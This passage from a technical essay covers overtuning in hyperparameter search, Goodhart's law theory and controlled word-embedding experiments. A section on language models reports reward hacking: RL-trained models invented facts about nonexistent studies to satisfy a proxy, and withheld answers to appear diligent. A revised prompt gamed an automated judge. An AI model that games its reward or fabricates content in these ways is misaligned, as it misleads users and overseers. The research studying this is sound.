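Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, set out to measure how common such losses are in practice. They look at the sequence of leaders in a search, meaning the configurations that had the best selection score at the time. Put in terms of scores where higher is better, their main definitions are:

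overtuning = best score on new data of any leader so far − score on new data of the current leader

meta-overfitting = selection score of the current leader − its score on new data

relative overtuning = overtuning / (best score on new data of any leader so far − score on new data of the first configuration)

An invented search with three successive leaders shows the difference:

| Leader | Selection score | Score on new data |
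| --- | --- | --- |
| First configuration | 80 | 78 |
| Next leader | 84 | 82 |
| Final leader | 86 | 81 |

Meta-overfitting is 86 − 81 = 5 points, the amount by which the final score is inflated. Overtuning is 82 − 81 = 1 point, because the search had already found a better configuration and replaced it. Relative overtuning is 1/4, since the search lost one of the four points it had gained. A relative overtuning above 1 means that the final configuration is worse than the first one tried. If the final leader had scored 83 on new data, meta-overfitting would be 3 points and overtuning would be zero.

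A configuration that would have been excellent on new data but never led the search doesn't count towards overtuning. Schneider and colleagues measure the loss from missing such a configuration with test regret, which compares the final leader with every configuration tried.

They ran almost no new searches. Instead they took the published records of seven earlier projects, which contain both the selection score and the score on separate test data for every configuration:

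| Record | What the models predicted | Configurations per search | Overtuning found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCNet | Numbers, from 4 tables of data | 62,208 | Almost none |
| LCBench | Classes, from 35 tables | 2,000 | Very little |
| PD1 | 18 deep-learning tasks, such as image recognition | At least 1,300 | Very little |
| WDTB | Classes or numbers, from 45 tables | About 400 | Strongest for classes scored by accuracy |
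| TabZilla | Classes, from 176 tables | About 29 | Stronger for neural networks than for boosted trees |
| TabRepo | Classes or numbers, from 175 tables | At least 30 | In over half of the searches, severe in over 15% |
| Reshuffling | One of two classes, from 10 tables | 500 | In over half of the searches, severe in over 15% |

In about 38.5 percent of all searches, no leader beat the first configuration by more than 0.001 on new data (a tenth of a percentage point, if the score is accuracy). Schneider and colleagues left these out because dividing by a gain close to zero gives meaningless values. Of the remaining searches, about 60 percent showed no overtuning, and 70 percent lost less than a tenth of their gain. About 10 percent lost their entire gain and ended with a configuration worse than the first.

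That 10 percent is therefore a share of only the searches that had something to gain, and corresponds to about 6 percent of all searches. The true share of harmful searches could be higher, because some of the excluded searches may also have ended below their starting point. But the scores on new data also come from finite test sets. If two leaders are equally good, the earlier one will look better about half the time by luck, and the search then counts as overtuned. So the 40 percent of searches with some overtuning probably include many where nothing was really lost.

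The FCNet searches had the most configurations but almost no overtuning, so a long search doesn't cause overtuning by itself. To find out what causes it, Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 random searches from the reshuffling record, in which the original researchers had systematically varied the conditions.

With 5,000 examples instead of 500, the odds of overtuning were about 47 percent lower, and overtuning was about a third smaller when it occurred. Testing on several splits of the data also helped. The odds of overtuning rose with the number of configurations tried, but levelled off well before the end of the search.

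*Metric.* Overtuning was somewhat more frequent with log loss, which takes into account how confident each prediction was, than with plain accuracy. But when it occurred, the share of the gain lost was less than half as large. With ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, the odds of overtuning were twice as high as with accuracy, but the losses were about 20 percent smaller. In LCBench, PD1 and FCNet, log loss was also the steadier score where the records allow a comparison. Triplet accuracy and the hit rate, like plain accuracy, count only right and wrong answers, so they may share its larger losses.

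Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two Bayesian optimisation programs, HEBO and SMAC3, across 250 configurations. Compared with random search, the odds of overtuning were about 9 percent higher with HEBO and 21 percent higher with SMAC3, but the losses were about a quarter smaller with either. HEBO also ended closer than random search to the best configuration it had tried, while SMAC3 showed no clear difference. One possible reason for the smaller losses is that Bayesian optimisation fits a smooth model to the scores, so a single lucky score is less likely to steer the search.

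The type of model mattered even more. The odds were five times as high with CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, as with a simple linear method. This fits what Cawley and Talbot saw with their flexible classifier.

Searching can be worthwhile even when it leads to overtuning. Schneider and colleagues give the example of one person who tries a single configuration and gets an error of 0.35 on new data, and another who tries ten and ends at 0.22 after passing over one at 0.20. Only the second person has overtuned, but their model is much better.

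Nearly all of these records come from models that predict a label or a number from a table of data, and none comes from a search over embedding settings, so the percentages can't be applied to word2vec or doc2vec. The reason for the losses still applies, because it depends only on the size of the scoring errors relative to the real differences between configurations. A set of 172 triplets is in the range where Schneider and colleagues found the most trouble. With a single split, their searches had 100 test cases for 500 examples and 1,000 for 5,000.

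### Why reused test sets have done less harm than theory allows

Researchers have long worried that the problem is worse when people use earlier test scores to design each new model. According to the theory summarised by Mania and colleagues, if someone fixes k models in advance and tests them on n cases, the largest error is of the order of √(ln k / n). If the models may depend on earlier scores, it can be as large as √(k/n). With 100 models and 10,000 test cases, the formulas give 2 and 10 percentage points respectively. Someone could produce the larger error on purpose by submitting many sets of random guesses, keeping those that score above chance and combining them by vote. The combined guesses would score well on that test set but no better than chance on any other.

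Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked for overfitting in 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle divides each test set into a public and a private part without telling contestants which cases belong to which. Contestants see their public score after every submission and can use it to improve their model. The private scores stay hidden until the end and decide the winner. If contestants had overfitted the public part, their private scores would be clearly lower than their public ones.

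In most competitions the two scores were nearly the same. For the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was usually within two points and fell about equally often in either direction. Five had larger gaps, but their test sets were very small or had two parts that were not drawn at random from the same data. One had only 90 public test cases, and another had about 4,000 cases from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues did find traces of overfitting. The differences were often larger than chance would explain, especially among the top tenth of submissions, but were typically below one point. The researchers suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

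These results agree with the calculation for equally good configurations. The most popular accuracy competition had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test cases. With that many cases, the standard error of a single score is at most 0.1 points, so even 35,247 independent and equally good submissions would inflate the best score by only about 0.4 points. With 90 cases, the standard error can be over 5 points.

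The Kaggle results differ from those of Schneider and colleagues partly because the two groups measured different things. Roelofs and colleagues measured how far the public scores were inflated, which is meta-overfitting, and deliberately left out changes in the ranking. Schneider and colleagues measured whether the search gave up a better configuration, expressing the loss as a share of the gain. A loss of 0.3 points hardly shows in a comparison of public and private scores, but it more than cancels a gain of 0.2 points from a search. Kaggle contestants also submit different models, some much better than others, so the real differences are often large compared with the noise. In a grid search over a few settings of one program, many configurations may be almost equally good. The overtuning that Schneider and colleagues studied most closely also came from searches with at most 5,000 examples,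 far fewer than the largest Kaggle competitions had.

A developer can use the number of configurations and test cases to estimate how much selection may have inflated the winning score. Candido's best score of 34.3 percent came from comparing 50 configurations on 14 fault reports. If scores were all-or-nothing and errors were independent, the best of 50 configurations that each had a true score of 14 percent would score around 35 percent. The best score is therefore almost no evidence that its settings were better than the others.

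Dynomant and colleagues compared 1,920 configurations but averaged each score over 15,000 abstracts, so luck could have added at most about 1.2 points to their winning score, and probably much less. Selection noise is therefore unlikely to explain the poor ratings that the doctors and librarians gave to doc2vec's suggestions. A more plausible explanation is that shared subject terms are an imperfect measure of an article's usefulness to a reader.

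## Theory: when optimising a stand-in helps and when it harms the goal

Goodhart's law concerns the mismatch between a proxy and the goal it stands for. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy, where the relation between interest rates and the money supply had broken down after the authorities began to rely on it. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) attributes the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

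### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy diverges from a goal. An imaginary music service can illustrate them. Its goal is to make good recommendations, but it picks the embedding that best groups songs by genre.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a proxy also selects for whatever makes the proxy differ from the goal. The highest-scoring embedding probably recommends well, because listeners care about genre. But it probably also captures fine genre distinctions that listeners don't care about, so its lead over other embeddings is smaller in recommendation quality than in the score.

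In extremal Goodhart, the relation between proxy and goal holds for ordinary configurations but fails for unusual ones. Widening the context window from 2 songs to 10 might improve both the genre score and the recommendations. Widening it to 100 might raise the score further but leave the vectors capturing little except genre, so that all jazz recordings had much the same neighbours. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) liken regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. They consider the extremal kind harder to anticipate because the change is sudden.

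Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the score in a way that doesn't depend on progress toward the goal. If the service inserts genre labels into the listening sessions used for training, songs of the same genre move closer together and the score rises, whether or not the recommendations improve. In adversarial Goodhart, other people react to the measure for their own ends. For example, a company that sells embedding models can tune them to the test its customers look at.

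A grid search with fixed data and a fixed test only selects among configurations. Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law can arise from selection alone, so they are the main risks here.

### Splitting the proxy into goal and discrepancy

El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the proxy as a sum:

M = G + ξ

Here M is a configuration's proxy score, G is its performance on the goal, and ξ (xi) is the discrepancy between them that would remain with unlimited test cases. This definition excludes selection noise, which could also be counted as part of ξ.

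Measure M, G and ξ from their averages over all configurations, and suppose that G and ξ are normally distributed and independent. For normal variables, the expected goal at a given proxy score lies on a straight line:

E[G | M = m] = m × Cov(G, M) / Var(M)

Since G and ξ are independent, Cov(G, M) = Var(G) and Var(M) = Var(G) + Var(ξ). Therefore

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) and show that it also holds approximately when the discrepancy isn't normally distributed but stays within a narrow range.

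If the two variances are equal, the fraction is 1/2, so half of any lead on the proxy is expected to carry over to the goal. Suppose that G and ξ each have a standard deviation of 2 points. The proxy then has a standard deviation of √8, or 2.83. The best of 100 normal draws is expected to lie 2.51 standard deviations above the average (see the calculation for selection noise), which is 7.1 points on the proxy. The expected gain on the goal is 3.5 points, compared with 5.0 for a perfect proxy. With 500 configurations, the expected lead on the proxy grows to 8.6 points and the gain on the goal to 4.3. A longer search still improves the goal, but only by half as much as it raises the proxy score.

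### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. Let a be the variance of G, b the variance of ξ and c their covariance. The line becomes

E[G | M = m] = m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The numerator is the covariance of G and M, and the denominator is the variance of M, which is always positive. So if c is below −a, the covariance is negative and the expected goal falls as the proxy rises.

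This can happen only if the discrepancy varies more than the goal, because a covariance can't be larger in size than √(ab). Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more, which rules the harmful case out of their result. A developer can't take that for granted. The table shows what happens when a = 1 and b = 4, so that the goal has a standard deviation of 1:

| Covariance of G and ξ | Change in the goal per point of proxy | Expected goal for the best of 100 |
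| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +0.20 | 1.12 above average |
| −0.5 | +0.125 | 0.63 above average |
| −1 | 0 | average |
| −1.5 | −0.25 | 0.89 below average |

In the last row, picking a configuration at random would be better than picking the one with the best proxy score, and searching more configurations makes the result worse. The configuration with the best proxy score out of 500 would be 1.07 below average on the goal. The proxy scores are exact, so this is not due to luck.

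A developer might want to suggest words that can replace each other, but score the vectors on human ratings of relatedness. A wider context window, which favours words from the same topic, would then raise the score but lower the share of usable suggestions. Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016) found negative correlations between word-similarity scores and performance on downstream tasks.

### How the tail of the discrepancy matters

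Some distributions have heavier tails than the normal distribution, meaning that the probability of a value falls more slowly as the value becomes more extreme. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal is independent of the goal, the tail of the discrepancy's distribution determines whether optimising the proxy hard is useful, useless or harmful.

Their argument is easiest to follow with a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compare a perfect configuration (G = 1) with a worthless one (G = 0). The table shows how many times more likely the perfect one is to reach a proxy score of at least m:

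| Distribution of ξ | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 7 | 110 | 15,000 |
| Exponential, mean 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Power law, density proportional to x^−3.5 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

If the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal is normally distributed, raising the threshold keeps increasing the expected goal value of the configurations above it, so optimisation remains useful. If the discrepancy is exponentially distributed, that expected value levels off at 0.66, compared with 0.5 for all configurations, and raising the threshold further doesn't help.

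If the discrepancy between proxy and goal follows a power law, selecting for very high proxy scores loses its advantage. A score of 10 almost always comes from a huge discrepancy, which a worthless configuration is nearly as likely to have as a perfect one. As the threshold rises, the expected goal climbs and then falls back towards 0.5, the expected value for a random pick. Optimising past the peak therefore harms the goal, though the result is no worse than picking at random. If the goal has a heavier power-law tail than the discrepancy, the proxy remains an excellent guide.

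Majka and El-Mhamdi classify the outcomes by what happens to the goal as selection becomes extreme:

| Case | Proxy among the top configurations | Expected goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Goodhart | Stays informative | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Correlation with the goal tends to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | May or may not stay informative | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Misleading | Falls to its minimum |

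When the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the case is benign if the goal varies more than the discrepancy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" for any negative correlation among the top candidates, which is a looser definition than the one from 2025. The power-law row is strong by their definition but weak by the 2025 one.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong case has a goal that follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and minimum 0. The discrepancy tends to be larger when the goal is low:

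P(ξ > x | G = g) = exp(−g × ((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)) for x > η

Here η is the smallest possible discrepancy, and b (no longer a variance) sets how fast the tail falls. Multiplying this probability by the density of the goal, e^(−g), gives an expression proportional to exp(−g × (x/η)^(b−1)). So among configurations with a discrepancy above x, the goal is again exponential, but its mean is only (η/x)^(b−1). Very high proxy scores come almost entirely from large discrepancies, and therefore

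E[G | M > m] ≈ (η/m)^(b−1) for large m

With η = 1 and b = 3, configurations that score above 100 on the proxy have an expected goal value of 0.0001, compared with 1 for a random configuration. With b = 4, the expected goal value of these high-scoring configurations is 0.000001. The lighter tail at b = 4 does more harm here because an extreme discrepancy then requires an even lower goal value.

Even when neither the goal nor the proxy's error has a heavy tail, a search can fail if the error depends on the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case where the goal is normally distributed and the error averages zero at every level of the goal but varies only for middling candidates. The very highest proxy scores then go almost entirely to middling candidates with large positive errors, and excellent candidates rank lower because no error raises their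 scores.

### What carries over to a grid search

These theorems describe what happens as the proxy score grows without limit, but triplet accuracy and hit rates can't exceed 100 percent. If the average configuration gets 80 percent of the triplets right, no configuration can beat that average by more than 20 points. Kwa and colleagues point out that values from a finite set are bounded and so can't be strictly heavy-tailed, though they may behave that way over the range that matters. They add that a bounded reward prevents their worst case, in which the proxy score rises greatly while the goal stays where it was. One freak result could still win a grid search. If 99 configurations have discrepancies within a point of each other and a flaw in the test gives the hundredth ten extra points, that one will probably come first.

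El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a limit on how selective one should be when the discrepancy between proxy and goal has a heavy tail. If the two have a correlation of 0.9, one should keep at least the top 49 percent of candidates. Keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. Picking the best of 100 configurations is just as selective, so almost every grid search would break this rule. But if proxy and goal are jointly normal, selecting by a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 brings 90 percent of the gain that a perfect proxy would. For bounded scores and a few hundred configurations, the jointly normal assumption is usually more realistic.

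El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a search over a single setting of a recommendation program, using a proxy that underestimated how much past recommendations shape a user's taste. Across 100,000 values of the setting, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best value scored 56,539 on the goal, while the value with the highest proxy score reached 986. Such a large gap was possible because a near-perfect recommendation could add up to 100,000 to the total and a slightly worse one far less, whereas triplet accuracy counts each case equally.

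Bounded scores offer no protection against negative covariance, which does its damage with ordinary values and few configurations. Nor do they protect against extremal effects at the edge of the grid. Consider an invented search over five window sizes:

| Window | Proxy score | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 78 | 60 |
| 10 | 81 | 63 |
| 20 | 83 | 64 |
| 40 | 84 | 61 |
| 80 | 85 | 55 |

A developer who measured the goal for the first three windows would see it rise with the proxy and might trust the proxy after that. The search would choose a window of 80, the worst of the five for the goal. Gordon Mohr advises extending a range whenever its highest or lowest value wins. This is sensible for finding the best proxy score, but it also moves the search to settings where nobody has checked that the proxy still follows the goal.

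Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can predict the point where optimisation becomes harmful, and conclude that the optimisation of general-purpose AI needs a limit. The problem is easier in a grid search because the list of configurations is short. A developer who can measure the goal for a few of them, including those at the edge of the grid, can find the turning point afterwards.

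### Measured curves from language models

The best-known comparisons of a proxy with its goal come from work on language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then optimise a language model against its scores. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, so they could compute both the proxy score and the gold score for any answer.

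They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to each question and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the program repeatedly adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The gold score followed

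best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores and less decline.

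A normally distributed proxy error that is independent of the goal can't explain the decline, because the expected goal value would then always rise with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed, and suggest that the errors depend on the goal.

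Later work has refined this picture. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons C used to train the proxy:

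gain ∝ √min(log C, KL)

They tested the dependence on C with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted closely, but growth proportional to log C fitted nearly as well. In its simplest form, the formula implies that going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to choosing among independent normal draws using noisy information about which is larger. This also describes a grid search fairly well.

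Optimising a proxy doesn't always make the gold score fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The gold score levelled off, and by the end of training 41 to 66 percent of the proxy gain had no matching gain in the gold score. That is close to the half expected when the goal and the proxy's error have equal variances, but the errors here were systematic. One proxy rewarded confident detail, and models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97 to 100 percent of tests. Another rewarded displays of diligence, and models trained on it left 67 to 98 percent of plain factual questions unanswered. Updating the proxy may help only briefly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, a 2026 paper on training with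 expert feedback, one proxy predicted only numerical scores. Reinforcement learning over-optimised it within 200 steps, and did so again after every update.

### Why choosing a configuration is a milder form of optimisation

Word2vec doesn't use the proxy score during training, so a grid search can pick an embedding that happens to score well because of a weakness in the test, but it can't train one to do so. Wang and colleagues observed this difference between selection and training in language models. For one pairing of model and proxy, formatting such as lists and headings accounted for 35 percent of the unearned gain after reinforcement learning, but none of it when they picked the best of 256 answers from the original model.

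A search over fewer candidates is also less likely to include one that exploits a rare flaw in the test. If one configuration in a thousand exploits the test, a random search over 100 has a 10 percent chance of including one, and a search over 500 has a 39 percent chance. An exploit of that frequency is practically certain to appear among Gao and colleagues' 60,000 answers. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a general version of this contrast, which they call Goldilocks' law. In their model, optimising an imperfect proxy can improve on the status quo if the optimiser's abilities are limited enough, but leads to catastrophe if the optimiser is sufficiently capable.

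Even a small search can harm the goal. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models, each used to select the best of up to 405 answers. The standard model's selections had the highest proxy scores but the lowest scores from the gold model. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, warns that a small change can have a large effect if it makes a common flaw more common. In one case, a revised prompt adopted vocabulary that an automated judge rewarded, which raised the pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. A developer who repeatedly studies the scores and redesigns the grid also moves closer to training on the proxy.

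Gao and colleagues' smooth curves are averages over many questions, but a developer usually makes a single choice. On the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, although its proxy score was much higher. The top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole and had the highest gold score, 0.55.

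## Controlled experiments: how the choice of proxy decides which settings win

To test whether the proxy changes which settings are best, researchers have to train many configurations on the same text and score each on several tests. If different settings then win on different tests, the text can't be the reason. Levy and colleagues ran the most complete experiment of this kind on word vectors.

### 672 configurations and eight tests

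They trained every configuration on the English Wikipedia of August 2013, about 1.5 billion words, and compared four methods. PPMI represents each word by its pointwise mutual information with every possible neighbour, with negative values set to zero. SVD compresses these long vectors to 500 numbers each. Skip-gram with negative sampling is the word2vec method, and GloVe fits vectors whose dot products approximate the logarithm of how often two words occur together.

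Many word2vec settings have counterparts in the other methods. For example, using k negative samples shifts word2vec's target by log k, and one can subtract the same amount from the PPMI values. Levy and colleagues therefore varied the same settings wherever a method allowed. They tried windows of 2, 5 and 10 words, subsampling on and off, 1, 5 and 15 negative samples, and exponents of 1 and 0.75. This gave 72 configurations for PPMI, 432 for SVD, 144 for skip-gram and 24 for GloVe, 672 in all.

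Six of the tests use human ratings of word pairs. Two of these come from WordSim, one for similarity and one for relatedness. In SimLex-999, raters judged strict similarity, so a related pair like car and road would score low. The other two tests use analogies. The 7,118 usable MSR questions all concern grammar ("good is to best as smart is to smartest"), while about half of the 19,258 Google questions concern facts such as capital cities.

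With a window of two words, the best configuration for each method and test scored over 6 points higher on average than one with all the optional features switched off. The largest gain was 15.7 points, for PPMI on the relatedness ratings. These are best-case figures, because the researchers picked the winners on the test data. When they instead tuned on one half of each test and scored on the other, then swapped the halves, the scores were only about one point lower on average. Picking winners on the test data therefore inflated the scores only slightly compared with the gains from tuning, but this check covers only new cases from the same test.

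### Topic, grammar and replaceability

The table shows skip-gram's scores for each window, with the other settings tuned separately for each test. The last two rows give the share of analogies answered correctly, and the other rows give the rank correlation with human ratings.

| Test | Window 2 | Window 5 | Window 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WordSim similarity | 0.789 | 0.772 | 0.794 |
| WordSim relatedness | 0.675 | 0.690 | 0.700 |
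| MEN | 0.773 | 0.772 | 0.775 |
| Mechanical Turk | 0.661 | 0.663 | 0.678 |
| Rare Words | 0.449 | 0.454 | 0.281 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.433 | 0.403 | 0.422 |
| Google analogies | 0.676 | 0.692 | 0.694 |
| MSR analogies | 0.617 | 0.605 | 0.520 |

A window of 10 scores highest on five tests, a window of 5 on one, and a window of 2 on two. A developer who tuned on the Google analogies would pick 10. With that window, skip-gram answers only 52.0 percent of the MSR questions correctly, even when the other settings are tuned for MSR. That is 9.7 points worse than with a window of 2. The standard error of the MSR score is about 0.6 points, so chance in the selection of questions can't explain the gap.

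Windows of 5 and 10 differ by only 0.2 points on the Google questions. This is less than the standard error of 0.3, and the difference reverses if the program multiplies the cosines in each question instead of adding them. A choice based on the Google score could therefore be due to chance, and the wrong choice would lower the MSR score by 8.5 points.

Levy and colleagues suspect that grammatical analogies depend on small function words such as "the". Wide windows add many other neighbours and so dilute the information from these words. Two further settings fit this explanation, as the next table shows. It gives the change, in percentage points, in skip-gram's best score when each setting is switched on and the others are tuned again:

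| Setting | WordSim relatedness | SimLex-999 | Google | MSR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearer neighbours count more | −1.5 | −0.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 |
| Subsampling of frequent words | +2.2 | −0.1 | −4.4 | −5.4 |
| Adding the neighbour vectors | +2.2 | −2.3 | −1.0 | −7.5 |
| 5 or 15 negative samples instead of 1 | +2.9 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +2.1 |
| Exponent 0.75 instead of 1 | +1.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 | 0.0 |

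Subsampling removes many function words and lowers the MSR score. Giving more weight to nearer neighbours raises the score for all four methods.

The third row shows a conflict between two kinds of similarity. Instead of discarding a word's neighbour vector, word2vec users can add it to the word's main vector. If x and y are the main vectors of two words and x′ and y′ are their neighbour vectors, the dot product of the sums is

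(x + x′) · (y + y′) = x · y + x′ · y′ + x · y′ + x′ · y

The terms x · y and x′ · y′ are large when the two words have similar surroundings and so could replace each other, as "car" and "train" could. The terms x · y′ and x′ · y are large when the words occur near each other, as "car" and "road" do, because training pushes these products towards the words' pointwise mutual information. Adding the neighbour vectors therefore makes related words look more alike. Skip-gram's relatedness score rose by 2.2 points and its SimLex score fell by 2.3. GloVe showed the same pattern more strongly, but SVD didn't.

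Widening the window from 2 to 10 also raised the relatedness score and lowered the SimLex score for all four methods. Most of these changes are small, and so are the test sets, with 999 pairs in SimLex and fewer than 353 in the relatedness set. The consistent direction across the four methods is therefore better evidence than any single change.

*Evaluating Word Embedding Hyper-Parameters for Similarity and Analogy Tasks* (Fanaeepour, Makarucha and Lau, 2018) used the same eight tests with a different method, Swivel, which also fits vectors to pointwise mutual information. It combined seven window sizes, five vector lengths and three amounts of Wikipedia text, for a total of 105 configurations. It found little difference between window sizes above four words or between vector lengths above 200.

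Their full results show that the conflict depends on vector length. The table compares windows of 1 and 32 words on the largest amount of text:

| Vector length | WordSim relatedness | SimLex-999 | MSR analogies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.490 → 0.397 | 0.222 → 0.211 | 0.072 → 0.046 |
| 100 | 0.613 → 0.634 | 0.338 → 0.296 | 0.376 → 0.283 |
| 500 | 0.667 → 0.688 | 0.370 → 0.368 | 0.423 → 0.404 |

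With vectors of 100 numbers, the wide window lowers scores by 4.2 points on SimLex and 9.3 on MSR. With 500 numbers, it lowers them by only 0.2 and 1.9. This may be because longer vectors have room for both topic and grammar, while shorter ones must lose some of one to capture the other. On the relatedness ratings, a wide window lowers scores for vectors of 20 numbers and slightly raises them for longer ones. A developer who tuned the window on short vectors to save time could therefore pick the wrong window for long ones, even when using the same test.

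### Rare words and popular songs

Skip-gram's largest drop is on Rare Words, a set of pairs that include uncommon words. Its score fell from 0.449 with a window of 2 to 0.281 with a window of 10, while its Google score rose from 0.676 to 0.694. The extra chance neighbours in wide windows, which should matter most for words with few occurrences, don't easily explain the pattern, because the Rare Words score hardly changed between windows of 2 and 5, then dropped sharply between 5 and 10 for all four methods. The smallest drop was GloVe's, from 0.416 to 0.266, and the largest was PPMI's, from 0.442 to 0.235. When Levy and colleagues trained skip-gram on seven times as much text, a window of 10 gave 0.451. In Fanaeepour and colleagues' results, the score rose from 0.388 to 0.427 between windows of 2 and 10, with vectors of 500 numbers and the smallest amount of text. The drop therefore looks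 like a peculiarity of one experiment, and the MSR analogies are better evidence of a conflict between tests.

Frequency matters in a different way for recommendations. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues ran their search of about 300,000 word2vec models, scored by next-item prediction, on four datasets of songs, products and news pages. They chose the settings on one set of cases and report the hit rate (HR@10, in percent) on another, so the size of the search doesn't inflate these figures:

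| Data | Default settings | Tuned, exponent kept at 0.75 | Exponent tuned too | Best exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30Music (listening sessions) | 11.16 | 22.24 | 23.75 | −0.5 |
| Deezer (listening sessions) | 8.13 | 14.43 | 15.73 | −0.5 |
| Online shop (purchases) | 22.21 | 26.17 | 26.34 | 1 |
| News site (clicks) | 3.07 | 24.14 | 26.26 | −1 |

On 30Music the hit rate more than doubled, rising by 12.6 points. The exponent contributed only 1.5 of those points, and the rest came from other settings. The best configuration with an exponent of 0.75 used 90 passes over the data instead of 5, a window of 3 instead of 5, and much stronger subsampling. Vector length, the number of negative samples and the learning rate (the size of each training step) made less than a 2 percent difference.

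Caselles-Dupré and colleagues use song popularity to explain why a negative exponent helps. Popular songs make up most of the true neighbours because they occur in more sessions. With a negative exponent, most of the negative samples are obscure songs. Training then pulls a popular song towards other popular songs and pushes it away from obscure ones, so the vectors separate songs by popularity. This helps predict the next song because songs in one session tend to be similarly popular. In text, by contrast, the most frequent words are mostly linking words such as "the", which matter little in ratings of word similarity.

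A service that wants to introduce listeners to obscure music might not want vectors that sort songs by popularity. Those vectors would still raise the next-item score, because the score is based on what people played.

The experiment replaced text with listening sessions and language tests with next-item prediction at the same time, so it doesn't show that the proxy alone changed the best exponent. The comparison of doc2vec vector lengths for Wikipedia and arXiv has the same problem. The data clearly matter, since the best exponent ranged from −1 to 1 across four datasets with the same kind of score. The shop, where the best exponent was 1, had a smaller gap between popular and unpopular items. The evidence for 0.75 in language is also narrower than its wide use suggests. Mikolov and colleagues compared it only with 0 and 1, and Levy and colleagues only with 1, so neither group tried a negative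 exponent. In Levy and colleagues' tests, choosing 0.75 over 1 changed skip-gram's best scores by at most 1.4 points.

A comparison within 30Music keeps the data fixed. Meta-Prod2vec is a version of word2vec that also uses the artist of each song. Tuned word2vec had a higher hit rate than tuned Meta-Prod2vec on all test cases, 23.75 to 20.85. But on pairs of songs that never occurred together in the training data, Meta-Prod2vec led by 8.84 to 8.29, because the artist's name helps when the program has no shared sessions to learn from. A developer who wants to recommend new releases would do better to choose a method by its score on those unseen pairs, even though word2vec has the higher overall hit rate.

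### Near and distant connections in a network

Graph embeddings assign a vector to each node in a network, such as a person or a protein. In *Graph Embedding Techniques, Applications, and Performance*, Goyal and Ferrara (2017) compared several methods on three tests. The reconstruction test measures how well the vectors reproduce the links used in training. For link prediction, they hid 20 percent of the links and checked whether the vectors could identify them. In node classification, a classifier uses the vectors to predict each node's label.

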